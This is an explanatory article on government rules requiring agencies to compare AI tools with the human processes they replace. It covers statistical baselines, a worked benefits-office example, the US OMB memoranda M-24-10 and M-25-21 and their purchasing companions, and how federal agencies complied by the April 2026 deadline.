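# Public procurement rules that require comparing AI tools with the processes they replace

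## What it means to compare an AI tool with the process it replaces

Governments buy and build software to sort applications, flag suspected fraud, score risks and draft letters, and more and more of it is AI. Caseworkers, fixed rules, older programs or some mix of these already did most of this work. That existing arrangement is the *incumbent process*. Its measured performance, such as its error rate, cost, speed or fairness, is the *baseline* against which an agency can judge a tool. Some governments now require agencies to make this comparison before they buy or deploy AI. The rules range from a line on a form to a ban on deploying a tool that does worse than the process it would replace.

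A vendor who describes a tool as "92% accurate" has not compared it with anything. If caseworkers now decide 90% of claims correctly, the tool would cut errors by a fifth. If they decide 97% correctly, it would more than double them. And if 92% of all claims are valid, a program that approves every claim would also be 92% accurate, though it would catch no invalid ones. The figure also does not show which mistakes the tool makes, whose claims the vendor tested it on, or what caseworkers do with its output.

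Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate on two different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so it was best to leave that task to the AI. People classifying pictures of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, so it was best to have people use it. Nobody could have worked this out from the AI's accuracy alone. Buyers will often struggle to find out how accurate people are without the AI, since AI researchers frequently don't measure it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of the standard tests for large language models, lists 305 papers out of 451 with no human baseline.

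### Three comparisons that go by one name

An agency that asks whether a tool "beats the current process" may be asking any of three questions, and the answers can differ.

Comparing an AI tool with the process it replaces may mean testing the tool against the staff. Both decide the same cases separately, and someone counts the mistakes. This test is fairly easy to arrange, but it addresses whether a public agency should hand the decisions over entirely, which the law often forbids.

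The comparison may be between staff with the tool and staff alone, which is closer to what most agencies are buying. The tool's own accuracy is then weak evidence of whether decisions will improve, because people can ignore good advice and follow bad advice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge at a first hearing either releases an arrestee on a signature or demands cash bail. In a random selection of hearings, the judge also saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that scores risk from age and criminal history. The interim data cover 1,891 first-arrest cases. Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it about 5.6 percentage points more often than those who had not, but were wrong just as often. The formula alone did worse than the judges,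 in particular by demanding bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. But 171 of the results came from experiments that had also measured the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) found that clinicians in six clinical settings did better with the model than without it, but worse than the model alone. In the mathematical model of *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a more capable AI can make the pair less accurate, depending on how far its evidence overlaps with the person's and how the person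 combines the two. The pooled figures are averages over very different experiments and do not predict results in a particular office. But they are a good reason to measure the tool alone as well as the staff with it, even where the tool will never decide alone.

Buyers most easily forget to compare the tool with options that don't use AI. A benefits office that wants fewer mistakes could hire more reviewers, shorten its form, or have a second person read every denial. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) raises this question for programmes that use predictions to ration help, such as the early-warning systems that over half of US public schools use to identify likely dropouts. Such programmes could spend money on things other than better prediction. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares two ways an agency could find more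 of the people in greatest need: paying for better predictions, or paying to screen more people with the predictions it has. In the paper's analysis, more screening always does more good unless the predictor explains either none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. This result is theoretical and covers one kind of programme, but a buyer who tests a tool only against current staffing will not discover whether more screening would do more good.

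### A worked example

Take an invented benefits office that decides 10,000 claims a year and gets 10% of them wrong. A tool gets 8% wrong. On a plain count the tool wins, with 800 errors against 1,000. Now suppose the errors divide like this:

| | Staff | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 300 | 600 |
| Wrongful payments | 700 | 200 |
| All errors | 1,000 | 800 |
| All errors, counting each wrongful denial three times | 1,600 | 2,000 |

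The tool makes 500 fewer wrongful payments and 300 more wrongful denials, so it is the better choice only if a wrongful denial is less than about 1.7 times as bad as a wrongful payment (500 divided by 300). Many people would say that refusing rent money to someone entitled to it is much worse than that, and for them the tool is the worse choice even though it makes fewer errors overall. The office doesn't need to agree on an exact weight, only on whether it is above or below 1.7. Ben-Michael and colleagues take this approach with the bail data. They fix the weight of one kind of error, vary the weight of the other, and work out the range over which each way of deciding is better.

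The number of claims the office must check before it can trust the gap between 10% and 8% depends on the standard of proof, which by convention is 5% significance and 80% power. At 5% significance, an office whose tool is no different from its staff will wrongly find a difference one time in twenty. At 80% power, an office whose tool differs from its staff by two points will detect the difference four times in five.

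Suppose staff decide one batch of claims and the tool decides a separate batch. Each decision is right or wrong, so its random scatter is the error rate multiplied by the success rate. That is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 for the staff and 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736 for the tool, or 0.1636 together. In statistical tables, the two conventions correspond to 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power. Their sum is 2.80, and its square is about 7.85. Multiplying the scatter by 7.85 and dividing by the square of the gap, 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, gives about 3,200 claims per group. That is 6,400 in all, nearly two thirds of a year's work. Because the gap is squared, smaller improvements take far more claims to prove. To tell 10% from 9%, the office would need about 13,500 claims per group, more than it decides in a year.

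The office can test fewer claims if staff and the tool both decide the same ones. Only claims where exactly one of them errs help show which is better. Suppose staff alone are wrong in 6% of claims and the tool alone is wrong in 4%, so that exactly one errs in 10%. The scatter then falls from 0.1636 to 0.10, and the same arithmetic gives about 1,960 claims, each decided twice. This reduction depends on staff and the tool making mistakes on many of the same claims. If their mistakes were unrelated, exactly one would err in 16.4% of claims, and the office would need about 3,200 shared claims.

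The harm in this example is much easier to detect than the benefit. Wrongful denials rise from 3% of claims to 6%, and about 750 claims per group would be enough to detect that. An office that counted only total errors could run a trial of that size, see no clear difference, and miss that the tool had doubled wrongful denials. To check for fairness, an office also needs to calculate the sample size separately for each group of claimants. The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, last updated in July 2025, therefore suggests over-sampling small groups.

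### Two problems of measurement

All of this requires knowing the right answer for every claim, but an office usually knows it only for the claims that somebody investigated. A fraud team learns the truth only about the people it looked into. A judge who demands bail never finds out how the arrestee would have behaved without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It can invalidate a comparison without anyone noticing, because the existing process determined which cases have known answers.

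This problem can be avoided when comparing judges who have the tool with judges who don't. The bail trial chose at random which hearings came with a recommendation, so the share of arrestees who would behave well if released should be the same in both groups. Nobody can count the people in either group whom the judge wrongly held to bail. But if judges with the recommendation correctly release more of the well-behaved, they must wrongly demand bail from fewer of them by the same amount. The difference in errors can therefore be measured even though neither error rate can. For the tool alone, Ben-Michael and colleagues can calculate only a range, because it did not itself release anyone.

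Offices without such a design fall back on indirect signs, and these mislead easily. The British guidance contains an invented case of a grants office whose officers use an AI system to flag possible fraud. Officers with the system reject 10% of some 20,000 applications, and officers without it reject 5% of another 20,000. The evaluators cannot tell which rejections were correct, so they look at successful appeals. They find the same rate in both groups and infer that the extra rejections did not come at the expense of legitimate applicants. That inference looks wrong. The rate is a share of rejected applications, and the officers with the system rejected 2,000 where the others rejected 1,000. Equal rates mean twice as many people who won their appeals, and so, if appeals are any guide, twice as many wrongful rejections. (People who never appeal don't show up at all.)

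Many offices have also never measured their own errors, and they may find many when they do. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt-collection cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had ruled for the debt collector by default, because the defendant didn't respond. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each such case, checking more than a dozen requirements. In 4% of the cases a major defect should have prevented the judgment, in 10% the court should have awarded less, and in 32% the paperwork needed correcting first. If the court had assumed that its own reviews were sound, it would have held any AI tool to an unfairly high standard. The audit covered only cases that ended in a judgment, so it could not have found any in which the court wrongly refused one.

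The study also shows how much work it takes to establish the right answers. Three trained law students independently read each case, taking about 14 minutes per reading, and the majority view became the right answer. At that pace, three readings of each of the benefits office's 1,960 claims would take nearly 1,400 hours. Even then, the right answer is somewhat uncertain. The readers' initial agreement was only 88% on whether a debt was recent enough to sue over and properly documented as such. Worledge and colleagues then tested an AI assistant with 66 law students. Those who used it were 6% more accurate and 26% faster than those who did not. But the unaided students had more time and resources than court staff get, so their score only approximates the court's baseline and probably overstates it.

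An agency that waits until the tool is running to measure its existing process may permanently lose the baseline. Khosravi and Huo point out that the organisation then sees only what its staff achieve with the tool. To find out what they would have achieved without it, the organisation has to pay someone an expert's hourly rate to redo cases unaided. The British guidance therefore includes an instruction to document "business as usual" precisely before introducing the AI.

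### What a rule can require, and where it can sit

Rules on comparison come in four strengths. The specimen clauses here are invented.

| Strength | Specimen clause |
|---|---|
| Name the alternatives | "The agency shall list the alternatives it considered, including one without AI." |
| State current performance | "The agency shall state the error rate, cost and speed of the current process." |
| Test the tool against the incumbent process | "The agency shall try the tool and the current process on comparable cases and record both results." |
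| Act on the result | "The agency shall not deploy the tool unless it performs at least as well as the current process." |

An agency can meet a duty to name alternatives with one sentence saying it considered adding staff. A duty to state current performance makes the agency examine its existing process, although the agency also chooses the year and the measure. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, note that people can manipulate even the baseline data in environmental assessments. An agency under a duty to test can find that the tool performs worse and still buy it. Only a duty to act on the result prevents this, and the force of that duty depends on what counts as performing "at least as well". In the benefits office, the tool meets that standard on total errors but not on wrongful denials. The duty's force also depends on *waivers*,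 written decisions by a responsible official to excuse a system from one or more required safeguards.

The stage of procurement at which a rule applies matters about as much as the rule's strength. British spending rules rely on a *business case*, a document that justifies public spending by comparing options, usually including carrying on as before. It is written early, when hiring more reviewers is still possible, so it is the natural place to compare the tool with options that don't involve AI. But often there is no tool to test yet, so its performance figures are forecasts, commonly from people who want the project to go ahead.

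An agency has leverage during the *procurement procedure*, meaning the tender, the scoring of bids and the contract, because it can require vendors who want the sale to prove their tools on its own cases. By then, however, the agency has generally decided to buy AI and is comparing vendors with one another. The British *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) refer buyers to a separate guide for help deciding whether to use AI at all. A procurement rule also misses tools that an agency builds itself or acquires without a purchase. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) gives examples of such acquisitions from American policing. The data company Palantir gave its software to the New Orleans police for free, Seattle's police acquired a surveillance drone through a federal grant, and police in New York and Los Angeles obtained surveillance technology with money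 from private foundations.

Reisman and colleagues wanted agencies to assess a system before deploying it, however they acquired it. An *impact assessment* is a document, usually a questionnaire, in which an agency records a system's purpose, benefits, risks and safeguards before using it. Canada's federal questionnaire is one example. Rules can require an assessment when an agency uses a system instead of when it buys one, or when the stakes of a decision are high, as the US federal memoranda on "high-impact AI" do. That category covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, safety or access to services. An assessment can catch wrongful denials that would not show up in a calculation of savings. But the agency fills it in, often from predictions, and, as Watkins and colleagues stress, writing down a harm does not repair it, so someone outside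 the agency must have the power to refuse the system.

A *public register* or *inventory* is a published list of the AI systems that a government uses, with set fields for each. It is usually published too late to stop a purchase, but it lets journalists and legislators compare agencies. They could see, for example, that forty offices report a benefit and three report a baseline. This works only if the form has a field for the baseline and agencies list their systems.

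## The US federal rule on high-impact AI

One clause in a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, requires US federal agencies to compare some of their AI tools with the processes those tools replace. The Trump administration issued the memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, on April 3, 2025. It replaced the Biden administration's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10. Both memoranda cover the use of AI, and each has a companion that covers buying it. The memoranda bind agencies but give the public no rights, so a claimant whom a tool wrongly refuses cannot rely on them to overturn the decision.

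### From "alternative strategies" to "existing agency processes"

M-24-10 applied to AI that affected people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency had to complete an impact assessment that stated the system's expected benefit. OMB wanted the benefit quantified where possible, for example as a reduction in costs or waiting times, which the agency could check once the system was running. An agency that could not quantify the benefit could describe it in words, but was then also supposed to show that AI suited the task better than "alternative strategies".

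Oddly, this meant that an office promising to cut waiting times from 40 days to 30 did not have to explain why it had not hired more reviewers instead, while an office promising claimants a better experience did. M-24-10 also did not require the agency to record current waiting times, although a promise to shorten them depends on knowing what they are.

OMB published a draft in November 2023, received 208 written comments and answered them in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). A few commenters feared that the draft would push agencies into adopting AI wholesale, and they proposed a firmer rule that agencies document AI's expected benefit relative to options without AI. OMB replied that the draft already directed agencies to decide, on evidence, whether AI suited a task, and that the final text kept this language. OMB did not add the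 proposed general duty.

The Trump administration's replacement, M-25-21, came closer to requiring a comparison with the existing process. The impact assessment must state the tool's expected benefit, in areas such as cost and customer experience, "as compared to existing agency processes". This applies to every high-impact system, even if the agency has no figures. The assessment must also cover the effects of "using or not using AI" and summarise direct costs and any expected savings.

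"Existing agency processes" is narrower than "alternative strategies" because it leaves out what the agency could do instead of what it does today. A slow, understaffed benefits office will find it easy to justify a tool against its current performance. Justifying the tool against spending the same money on reviewers may be much harder, but M-25-21 does not require that comparison.

The wording about not using AI is loose, but it could still improve how agencies assess these tools. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, discusses REACH VET, a Department of Veterans Affairs programme that uses predictive models to find veterans at higher risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. Langevin worries that the models could flag some veterans wrongly and miss others who are at risk. An agency that also has to consider not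 using the model must think about the veterans whom clinicians would miss on their own. However, the wording also lets an agency make a mediocre tool look good by dwelling on the failings of its current process.

Set against the four strengths of requirement, the two memoranda compare as follows.

| Strength | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Name the alternatives | Only if the agency could not quantify the benefit, but then any alternative strategy | Always, but only the existing process and not using AI |
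| State current performance | Not required, though a target such as shorter waits implies it | Implied by the comparison, but a description in words is enough |
| Test the tool against the incumbent process | Not required; the agency tests the tool alone, in realistic conditions | Not required; the agency tests the tool alone, with less instruction on how |
| Act on the result | Do not use AI if its benefits do not meaningfully outweigh its risks, or if tests do not show the benefits | No such instruction; an official signs to accept the risk |

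M-25-21 is stronger on the first two, apart from its narrower range of alternatives. M-24-10 was clearly stronger on the last.

### What became of the instruction not to proceed

M-24-10 said agencies should not use an AI tool if its benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" its risks, or if testing did not show that it would deliver its benefits with its risks under control. An independent office also had to check that the expected benefits outweighed the risks. "Should" is weaker than "must", but OMB treated the instruction as a real limit. When commenters asked for outright bans on uses such as predictive policing and emotion recognition, OMB refused and pointed out that the memorandum already directed agencies not to use AI that failed this test.

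The instruction did not compare the tool with the staff. It weighed the tool's benefits against its own risks, and a tool can pass that test while a cheaper alternative would do more good. Still, it came close to the right question. In the invented benefits office, where the tool makes 500 fewer wrongful payments and 300 more wrongful denials, somebody would have had to decide whether the gain meaningfully outweighed the harm. (OMB did not define "meaningfully".)

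M-25-21 dropped the instruction and added no equivalent. It requires agencies to document both the benefits and the risks, but leaves the decision to whoever signs. Langevin describes the change as a move from a precautionary approach to "a benefit-and-risk tradeoff model" in which somebody explicitly accepts the risk. This is only partly right, because M-24-10 also involved a trade-off but prescribed its outcome.

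The body of OMB's 2025 text still contains two weaker limits. Agencies must stop using high-impact AI if they cannot properly mitigate its risks, and they must have a plan for suspending it when it is not performing "at an appropriate level". The performance of the existing process would be a sensible choice for that level, and agencies could already adopt it, but they are not required to.

### The 2025 procedure, step by step

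An agency first decides whether a system is high-impact, which depends mainly on whether its output is a principal basis for significant decisions. OMB lists fifteen kinds of use that it presumes are high-impact, including deciding benefit claims, detecting benefit fraud, diagnosing patients and assessing the risk posed by people who apply to enter the country. A system can be high-impact even if a person approves each decision.

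An agency can rebut the presumption by having an official explain in writing to the chief AI officer, whom every agency must appoint, why the system does not meet the definition. The agency also publishes a summary. The argument will usually be about the words "principal basis". OMB accepts in a footnote that AI can be part of a listed process without its output being a principal basis for the decision. An agency that decides a score is only advice does not have to make the comparison, even though a score that caseworkers nearly always follow can affect as many people as a program that decides alone. An office that replaces its caseworkers with a points formula written by hand does not have to make the comparison either, because OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that run entirely on rules set by people.

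An agency must test a high-impact system before deploying it. The tests must reflect expected real-world outcomes and identify the expected benefits. If the agency cannot inspect a vendor's model, it must test it another way, such as by sending it queries and studying the answers. The tests need not measure how well staff do the same work. The benefits office could meet the requirement by running its tool on 2,000 past claims and finding that it gets 8% of them wrong, without ever learning that its caseworkers get 10% wrong or that they wrongly deny half as many people as the tool does.

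The agency makes the comparison in the next step, the impact assessment, where it must support the expected benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis". Because of the "or", an agency can compare the tool with the existing process without measuring either. For example, it might write, "Staff now review each claim by hand, which delays payment. The tool will free them to concentrate on complex cases." This identifies the existing process and explains why the tool should improve on it.

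M-25-21 lets agencies use either numbers or qualitative descriptions, whereas M-24-10 made numbers the norm and descriptions the fallback. One can argue for allowing descriptions because errors are often hard to measure, some tools do work that nobody did before, and a strict demand for figures would lead to some invented ones. M-24-10's fallback already addressed these problems.

The separate item on costs is a firmer requirement to compare, because an agency can't estimate savings without knowing what it spends now. Agencies are therefore most likely to give a figure for the current process's cost, while its error rate is easier to describe without one. For example, an agency could report a saving of $2 million and say only that accuracy improved.

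An independent reviewer, who must work inside the agency and must not have helped develop the system, then reads the assessment and identifies concerns or gaps. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the official who will accept the risk. A good reviewer would notice that the comparison has no figures, but M-25-21 gives the reviewer no power to send it back. Under M-24-10, the chief AI officer, an oversight board or another office that already had testing duties was responsible for this review.

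In the last step, an official signs to accept the risk. OMB tells agencies to give this authority to trained officials at "the lowest appropriate level", and encourages them to choose people who are accountable for the results of the work in which the agency uses the AI. These officials know the programme, and their signature records who made the decision. But they will often be the people who wanted the tool, and OMB gives them no standard for deciding when a risk is too great to accept.

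Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document these practices, along with others on monitoring, training, human oversight, appeals and public feedback. They must switch off any high-impact system that does not comply. The rule therefore penalizes agencies for skipping a step, not for a bad result. The benefits office could complete the assessment by recording that its tool will double wrongful denials, describing what the office will do for the people affected, passing on the reviewer's objection and obtaining a signature. Another office with a better tool would have to turn it off if it had not done the assessment.

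### Pilots and waivers

A pilot can avoid most of this. M-25-21 exempts pilot programmes from the minimum practices on four conditions:

- The pilot is of limited scale and duration.
- The chief AI officer certifies that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- People who may interact with the AI can opt in and out where possible, with enough notice to decide.
- The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

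OMB sets no maximum number of people or months for a pilot. M-24-10 had no general exemption for pilots, but it did exempt AI that an agency was using solely to evaluate a possible purchase, or solely in controlled tests to meet the memorandum's requirements. It encouraged pilots as a final stage of testing, with monitoring and safeguards.

This exemption matters for the comparison because a pilot is often the last time the old and new processes run side by side, which makes it the easiest time to measure both. An agency could use the lighter rules well by randomly assigning claims to staff with and without the tool, then basing its assessment on the results. But M-25-21 also allows an agency to run the tool for six months, hear that people liked it, and begin the assessment with no baseline.

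The opt-in condition is fair to the people involved, but it further complicates the comparison because those who choose the AI may have simpler claims or be more comfortable with computers than those who don't. If the agency compared the two groups, it would partly be measuring those differences. To avoid this, it would have to recruit volunteers first and then randomly choose which of them got the AI.

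Waivers are for systems in full use. An agency's chief AI officer may grant one after finding, in writing, that following a requirement would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment" to critical work. The finding must rest on a risk assessment of that system in its particular setting. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must certify every year that the waiver is still valid, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency also publishes a summary with the justification. The requirements that can be waived include the impact assessment, which contains the comparison.

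OMB's 2024 memo, M-24-10, used the same two grounds in the same words, although Langevin reads the "unacceptable impediment" ground as broader and more permissive than the Biden administration's rule. OMB also added the annual certification and the published summaries in M-24-10, after commenters complained that chief AI officers would have too much discretion. The Trump administration instead loosened the treatment of pilots.

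M-24-10 also had a special waiver that came closer to a real comparison than anything in its impact assessment. Where practicable, agencies had to let people opt out of AI that affected their rights and have a human handle their case. A chief AI officer could waive this requirement by demonstrating that the human alternative would be less fair, for instance because it disadvantaged a protected group, or that it would cause the agency undue hardship. An agency could therefore be asked to prove that its staff did worse than its software, but only when it wanted to stop offering the human alternative. M-25-21 has an opt-out only for pilots and no longer includes this waiver.

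### The rules on buying AI

OMB released *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, on the same day as its companion, M-25-21. M-25-22 covers contracts that result from solicitations (invitations to bid) issued on or after September 30, 2025, and extensions of older contracts after that date. It excludes common commercial products with some AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text. It covers a purchase from start to finish but never requires an agency to compare vendors' offerings with its existing process.

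The agency first forms a team from across the organisation, lists possible risks, and makes an initial judgement of whether the system is likely to have high-impact uses. The team does not have to ask whether the office needs AI for the job or record how well the office does the job now.

During market research, the agency should seek demonstrations in conditions close to those in which it would use the system. OMB also recommends basing requirements on results instead of technical specifications. An agency thinking of paying a vendor extra for good performance must consider whether its metrics can measure "baseline performance of the AI systems or services". This baseline is the AI's own performance, so that the agency can tell whether the vendor has improved it.

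The agency must disclose in the solicitation, where practicable, that it plans a high-impact use. It must also tell vendors there what documentation they will have to supply, and OMB suggests that agencies ask for enough to complete the impact assessment. This documentation helps with the parts of the assessment about data and model capability. A vendor cannot document the process being replaced, because only the agency has the records of what its caseworkers decided.

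When it evaluates bids, the agency must test the proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable". The contract must then let it go on monitoring and evaluating the one it buys. For any independent evaluation, it has to use data that it has defined itself. The data should resemble what the system will meet in practice, and the vendor should have no access to it. (This fits poorly with M-25-21, under which an agency without access to a model may hand its evaluation data to the vendor and get results back.)

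These are good rules, and they give an agency most of what it needs to compare an AI tool with its caseworkers. Establishing the right answers for a set of claims that no vendor has seen takes a lot of work. Once an office has done that, it can give the same claims to some of its caseworkers and count their mistakes too. OMB does not ask for this step, though it would add fairly little work.

The provision in M-25-22 that comes closest to requiring a comparison with the replaced process applies after the purchase. During the contract, agencies "should", to the extent practicable, arrange periodic evaluations of the system's value that take into account "comparative system effectiveness and efficiency". OMB does not specify what they should compare the system with. An agency could choose its former process, but it may no longer be running that process, and a comparison with a rival product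 would also satisfy the wording. For the end of the contract, OMB focuses on the agency's ability to move its data to another vendor. M-25-22 does not address agencies that want to return the work to people.

The Biden administration's purchasing memorandum, OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), or M-24-18, was longer and in many respects stricter, but it did not require the comparison either. Its text under "Ensure Performance Justifies Use" required only that an agency's performance requirements make the system appropriate for its expected uses, as far as practicable, although the heading suggests a comparison.

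M-24-18 required agencies buying generative AI for general use across an organisation to compare the performance, cost, safety, security and trustworthiness of the available products, and to consider "a range of alternatives". OMB meant other AI products, since the same passage forbids favouring proprietary systems over open-source ones merely because they are proprietary. M-25-22 has no equivalent passage.

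M-24-18 had little time to influence purchases. Its rules for contracts involving rights or safety took effect in December 2024, but the rest applied only to solicitations issued from March 23, 2025, and the Trump administration rescinded the whole memorandum eleven days later. Because M-25-22 applied only after a 180-day delay, neither memorandum covered ordinary AI solicitations issued between April 3 and September 30, 2025.

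### When the comparison comes after the contract

An agency must finish its impact assessment before it deploys a system, but it may have bought the system long before then. The benefits office might invite bids in January, test three tools in March, sign a contract in June and write its assessment in September. If it then discovers that the winning tool wrongly denies twice as many people as its caseworkers do, it has already spent money and probably announced the project. In January it could have hired reviewers instead of buying a tool, but by September its options are to ask the vendor for changes, use the tool for something less important, or accept the risk.

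Whether an office measures its staff's performance before inviting bids also affects which tool wins. The agency's tests rank vendors against one another. Suppose one tool makes the fewest errors overall but issues more wrongful denials than the staff, while another makes slightly more errors but issues no more wrongful denials than the staff. An office that had measured its staff first could require tools to match or beat the staff's rate of wrongful denials, and the second tool would win. An office that had not would probably buy the first.

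M-25-22 connects the two sets of rules. Contracts must ensure compliance with the minimum practices for high-impact uses, and before choosing a vendor the agency should check bids for anything that would make compliance difficult. An agency could therefore draft its assessment, including the comparison, while it plans the purchase. But the contract only has to make compliance possible later, and a vendor can promise to cooperate fully with an assessment that nobody has begun. According to Langevin, the Federation had already found that agencies and vendors struggled to work out when in an acquisition they should assess risks and impacts.

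Attaching the comparison to use still has advantages. It covers tools that an agency never bought, or bought years ago for another purpose. It also suits general-purpose systems, which an agency may buy once and use for hundreds of tasks. In its answers to commenters in 2024, OMB gave the example of a program that summarises text. Testing it for summaries of news articles is very different from testing it for reviews of veterans' benefit applications. When the agency signs the contract, it may not know that anyone will use the program for benefits, so it cannot yet identify the process to compare it with.

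That argument is weaker for a tool that an agency buys for a single job, such as screening benefit claims, because the agency knows from the start which process the tool would replace. The rule on use also has a gap for general-purpose systems. A chatbot that thousands of employees use to draft emails is not a principal basis for decisions about anyone's benefits, so neither memorandum requires the agency to compare it with the existing way of working, however much the chatbot costs.

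In March 2026 Langevin still described M-25-21 as the rule in force, applying in addition to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the general rulebook for federal purchasing. A change to that rulebook or to standard contract clauses would close the gap only if it made agencies measure their existing process before inviting bids. Adding more duties for vendors would not be enough, because vendors do not know how often an agency's caseworkers are wrong.

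## How US agencies carried out the federal rule

The public can track how agencies carry out M-25-21 mainly through the short entries in the AI inventories that agencies publish each year. Most of the impact assessments, which should contain the comparison with the existing process, are not public. The other evidence comes from what agencies told reporters when the compliance deadline passed on April 3, 2026, and from a few audits.

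### What the inventory asks

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* lists the fields for the latest inventories. Every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had to publish its inventory by January 28, 2026. Six of the fields are relevant to comparing AI tools with the processes they replace.

| Field | Answer | Which uses | What it can show about the comparison |
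|---|---|---|---|
| The problem the AI should solve | Free text | All stages | Perhaps a description of the existing process |
| Expected benefits | Free text | All stages | A forecast, with or without figures |
| Data used to train or evaluate the model | Free text | Depends on stage | What the agency tested the tool on |
| Pre-deployment testing | Multiple choice | Deployed, high-impact | That somebody tested the tool |
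| Impact assessment completed | Multiple choice | Deployed, high-impact | That the document exists |
| Independent review | Multiple choice | Deployed, high-impact | That somebody else looked at the use |

The 2025 form has no field for what the work costs now, how long it takes, how often staff get it wrong, or whether the AI tool does better. The form in OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) had no such field either. It included a question on whether the agency had tested the tool in real-world conditions, but OMB replaced that in 2025 with a question on testing before deployment.

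An agency can still describe its existing process under "problem", and some do. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses a system from Palantir to extract details about separated migrant families from free text. In its inventory entry, quoted in FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* (2026), the department wrote that staff had tracked this information "manually and inconsistently". The entry identifies the existing process and its main fault, but without error rates for the staff and the software, readers can't tell how much the software helped.

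A reader can infer a little more from a "yes" under "impact assessment completed". M-25-21 requires the assessment to compare the expected benefit with existing agency processes, so the agency should have a document that does this. The reader cannot infer that the document contains figures, that anyone measured the staff's performance, or that the tool performed better. The hypothetical benefits office whose tool doubles wrongful denials could truthfully answer "yes" to all three multiple-choice questions in the table.

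A blank is even harder to interpret. It may mean that the agency skipped the assessment, that it completed it but left the field empty, or that the question does not apply because the tool is still a pilot.

OMB lets agencies report twenty common AI uses collectively, including drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code, instead of giving each tool its own inventory entry. Agencies may also withhold entries that the law protects from disclosure, though not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. Many uses may therefore have no public entry of their own. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counted 126 active AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in June 2025. The IRS is one bureau of the Treasury, whose entire public inventory for 2025 has 129 entries.

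### The count in spring 2026

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025 and labelled 445 of them high-impact. These totals come from OMB's combined file of the agencies' lists and are reproduced in *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party register. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the growth since 2024 at 69%, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 105% because it starts from a lower 2024 total. Part of the growth is due to better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* (2026) that the agency had started listing research projects it used to leave out.

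The number of high-impact uses varies widely by agency. Veterans Affairs has 215, Justice 114, Homeland Security 55 and Energy 29. HHS has the longest inventory, with 447 uses, but classifies only two as high-impact. According to the inventory, neither is in full operation.

Agencies listed another 110 uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Many explained that the AI's output was not a "principal basis" for a decision. Brookings also matched entries across the two years and found 32 uses that had the Biden administration's equivalent labels in 2024 but lost them in 2025. Nine of these were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. Agencies gave the same "principal basis" explanation for more than half of the 32. Another 175 uses kept the stricter label, so most agencies did not use the change of administration to clear their lists of such uses.

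The register lists a completed impact assessment for 37 of the 445 uses, an assessment in progress for 91, and no answer for 317. Some of the 317 were pilots or unfinished projects that did not have to answer, so that figure overstates noncompliance. Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses and still found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information.

Both counts probably leave out work that agencies did just before the deadline. Veterans Affairs alone says it has met the requirements for 90 deployed uses, while OMB's file shows 37 completed assessments across the whole government. These figures are consistent only if OMB's file predates the department's update.

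### What happened at the deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* (2026), the news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to make their high-impact AI uses comply with the rule by April 3 or shut them down.

Two departments, Labor and Veterans Affairs, said they had complied in full. Labor has one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details from records. Veterans Affairs filled in all nine safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include help with reading colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them, which exempted them from the requirements.

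Other agencies had partly complied. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was not complete. The State Department's two remaining high-impact uses had no information about appeals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had one deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet all the requirements. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, said it had not needed to shut anything down, though its inventory does not sort uses by risk.

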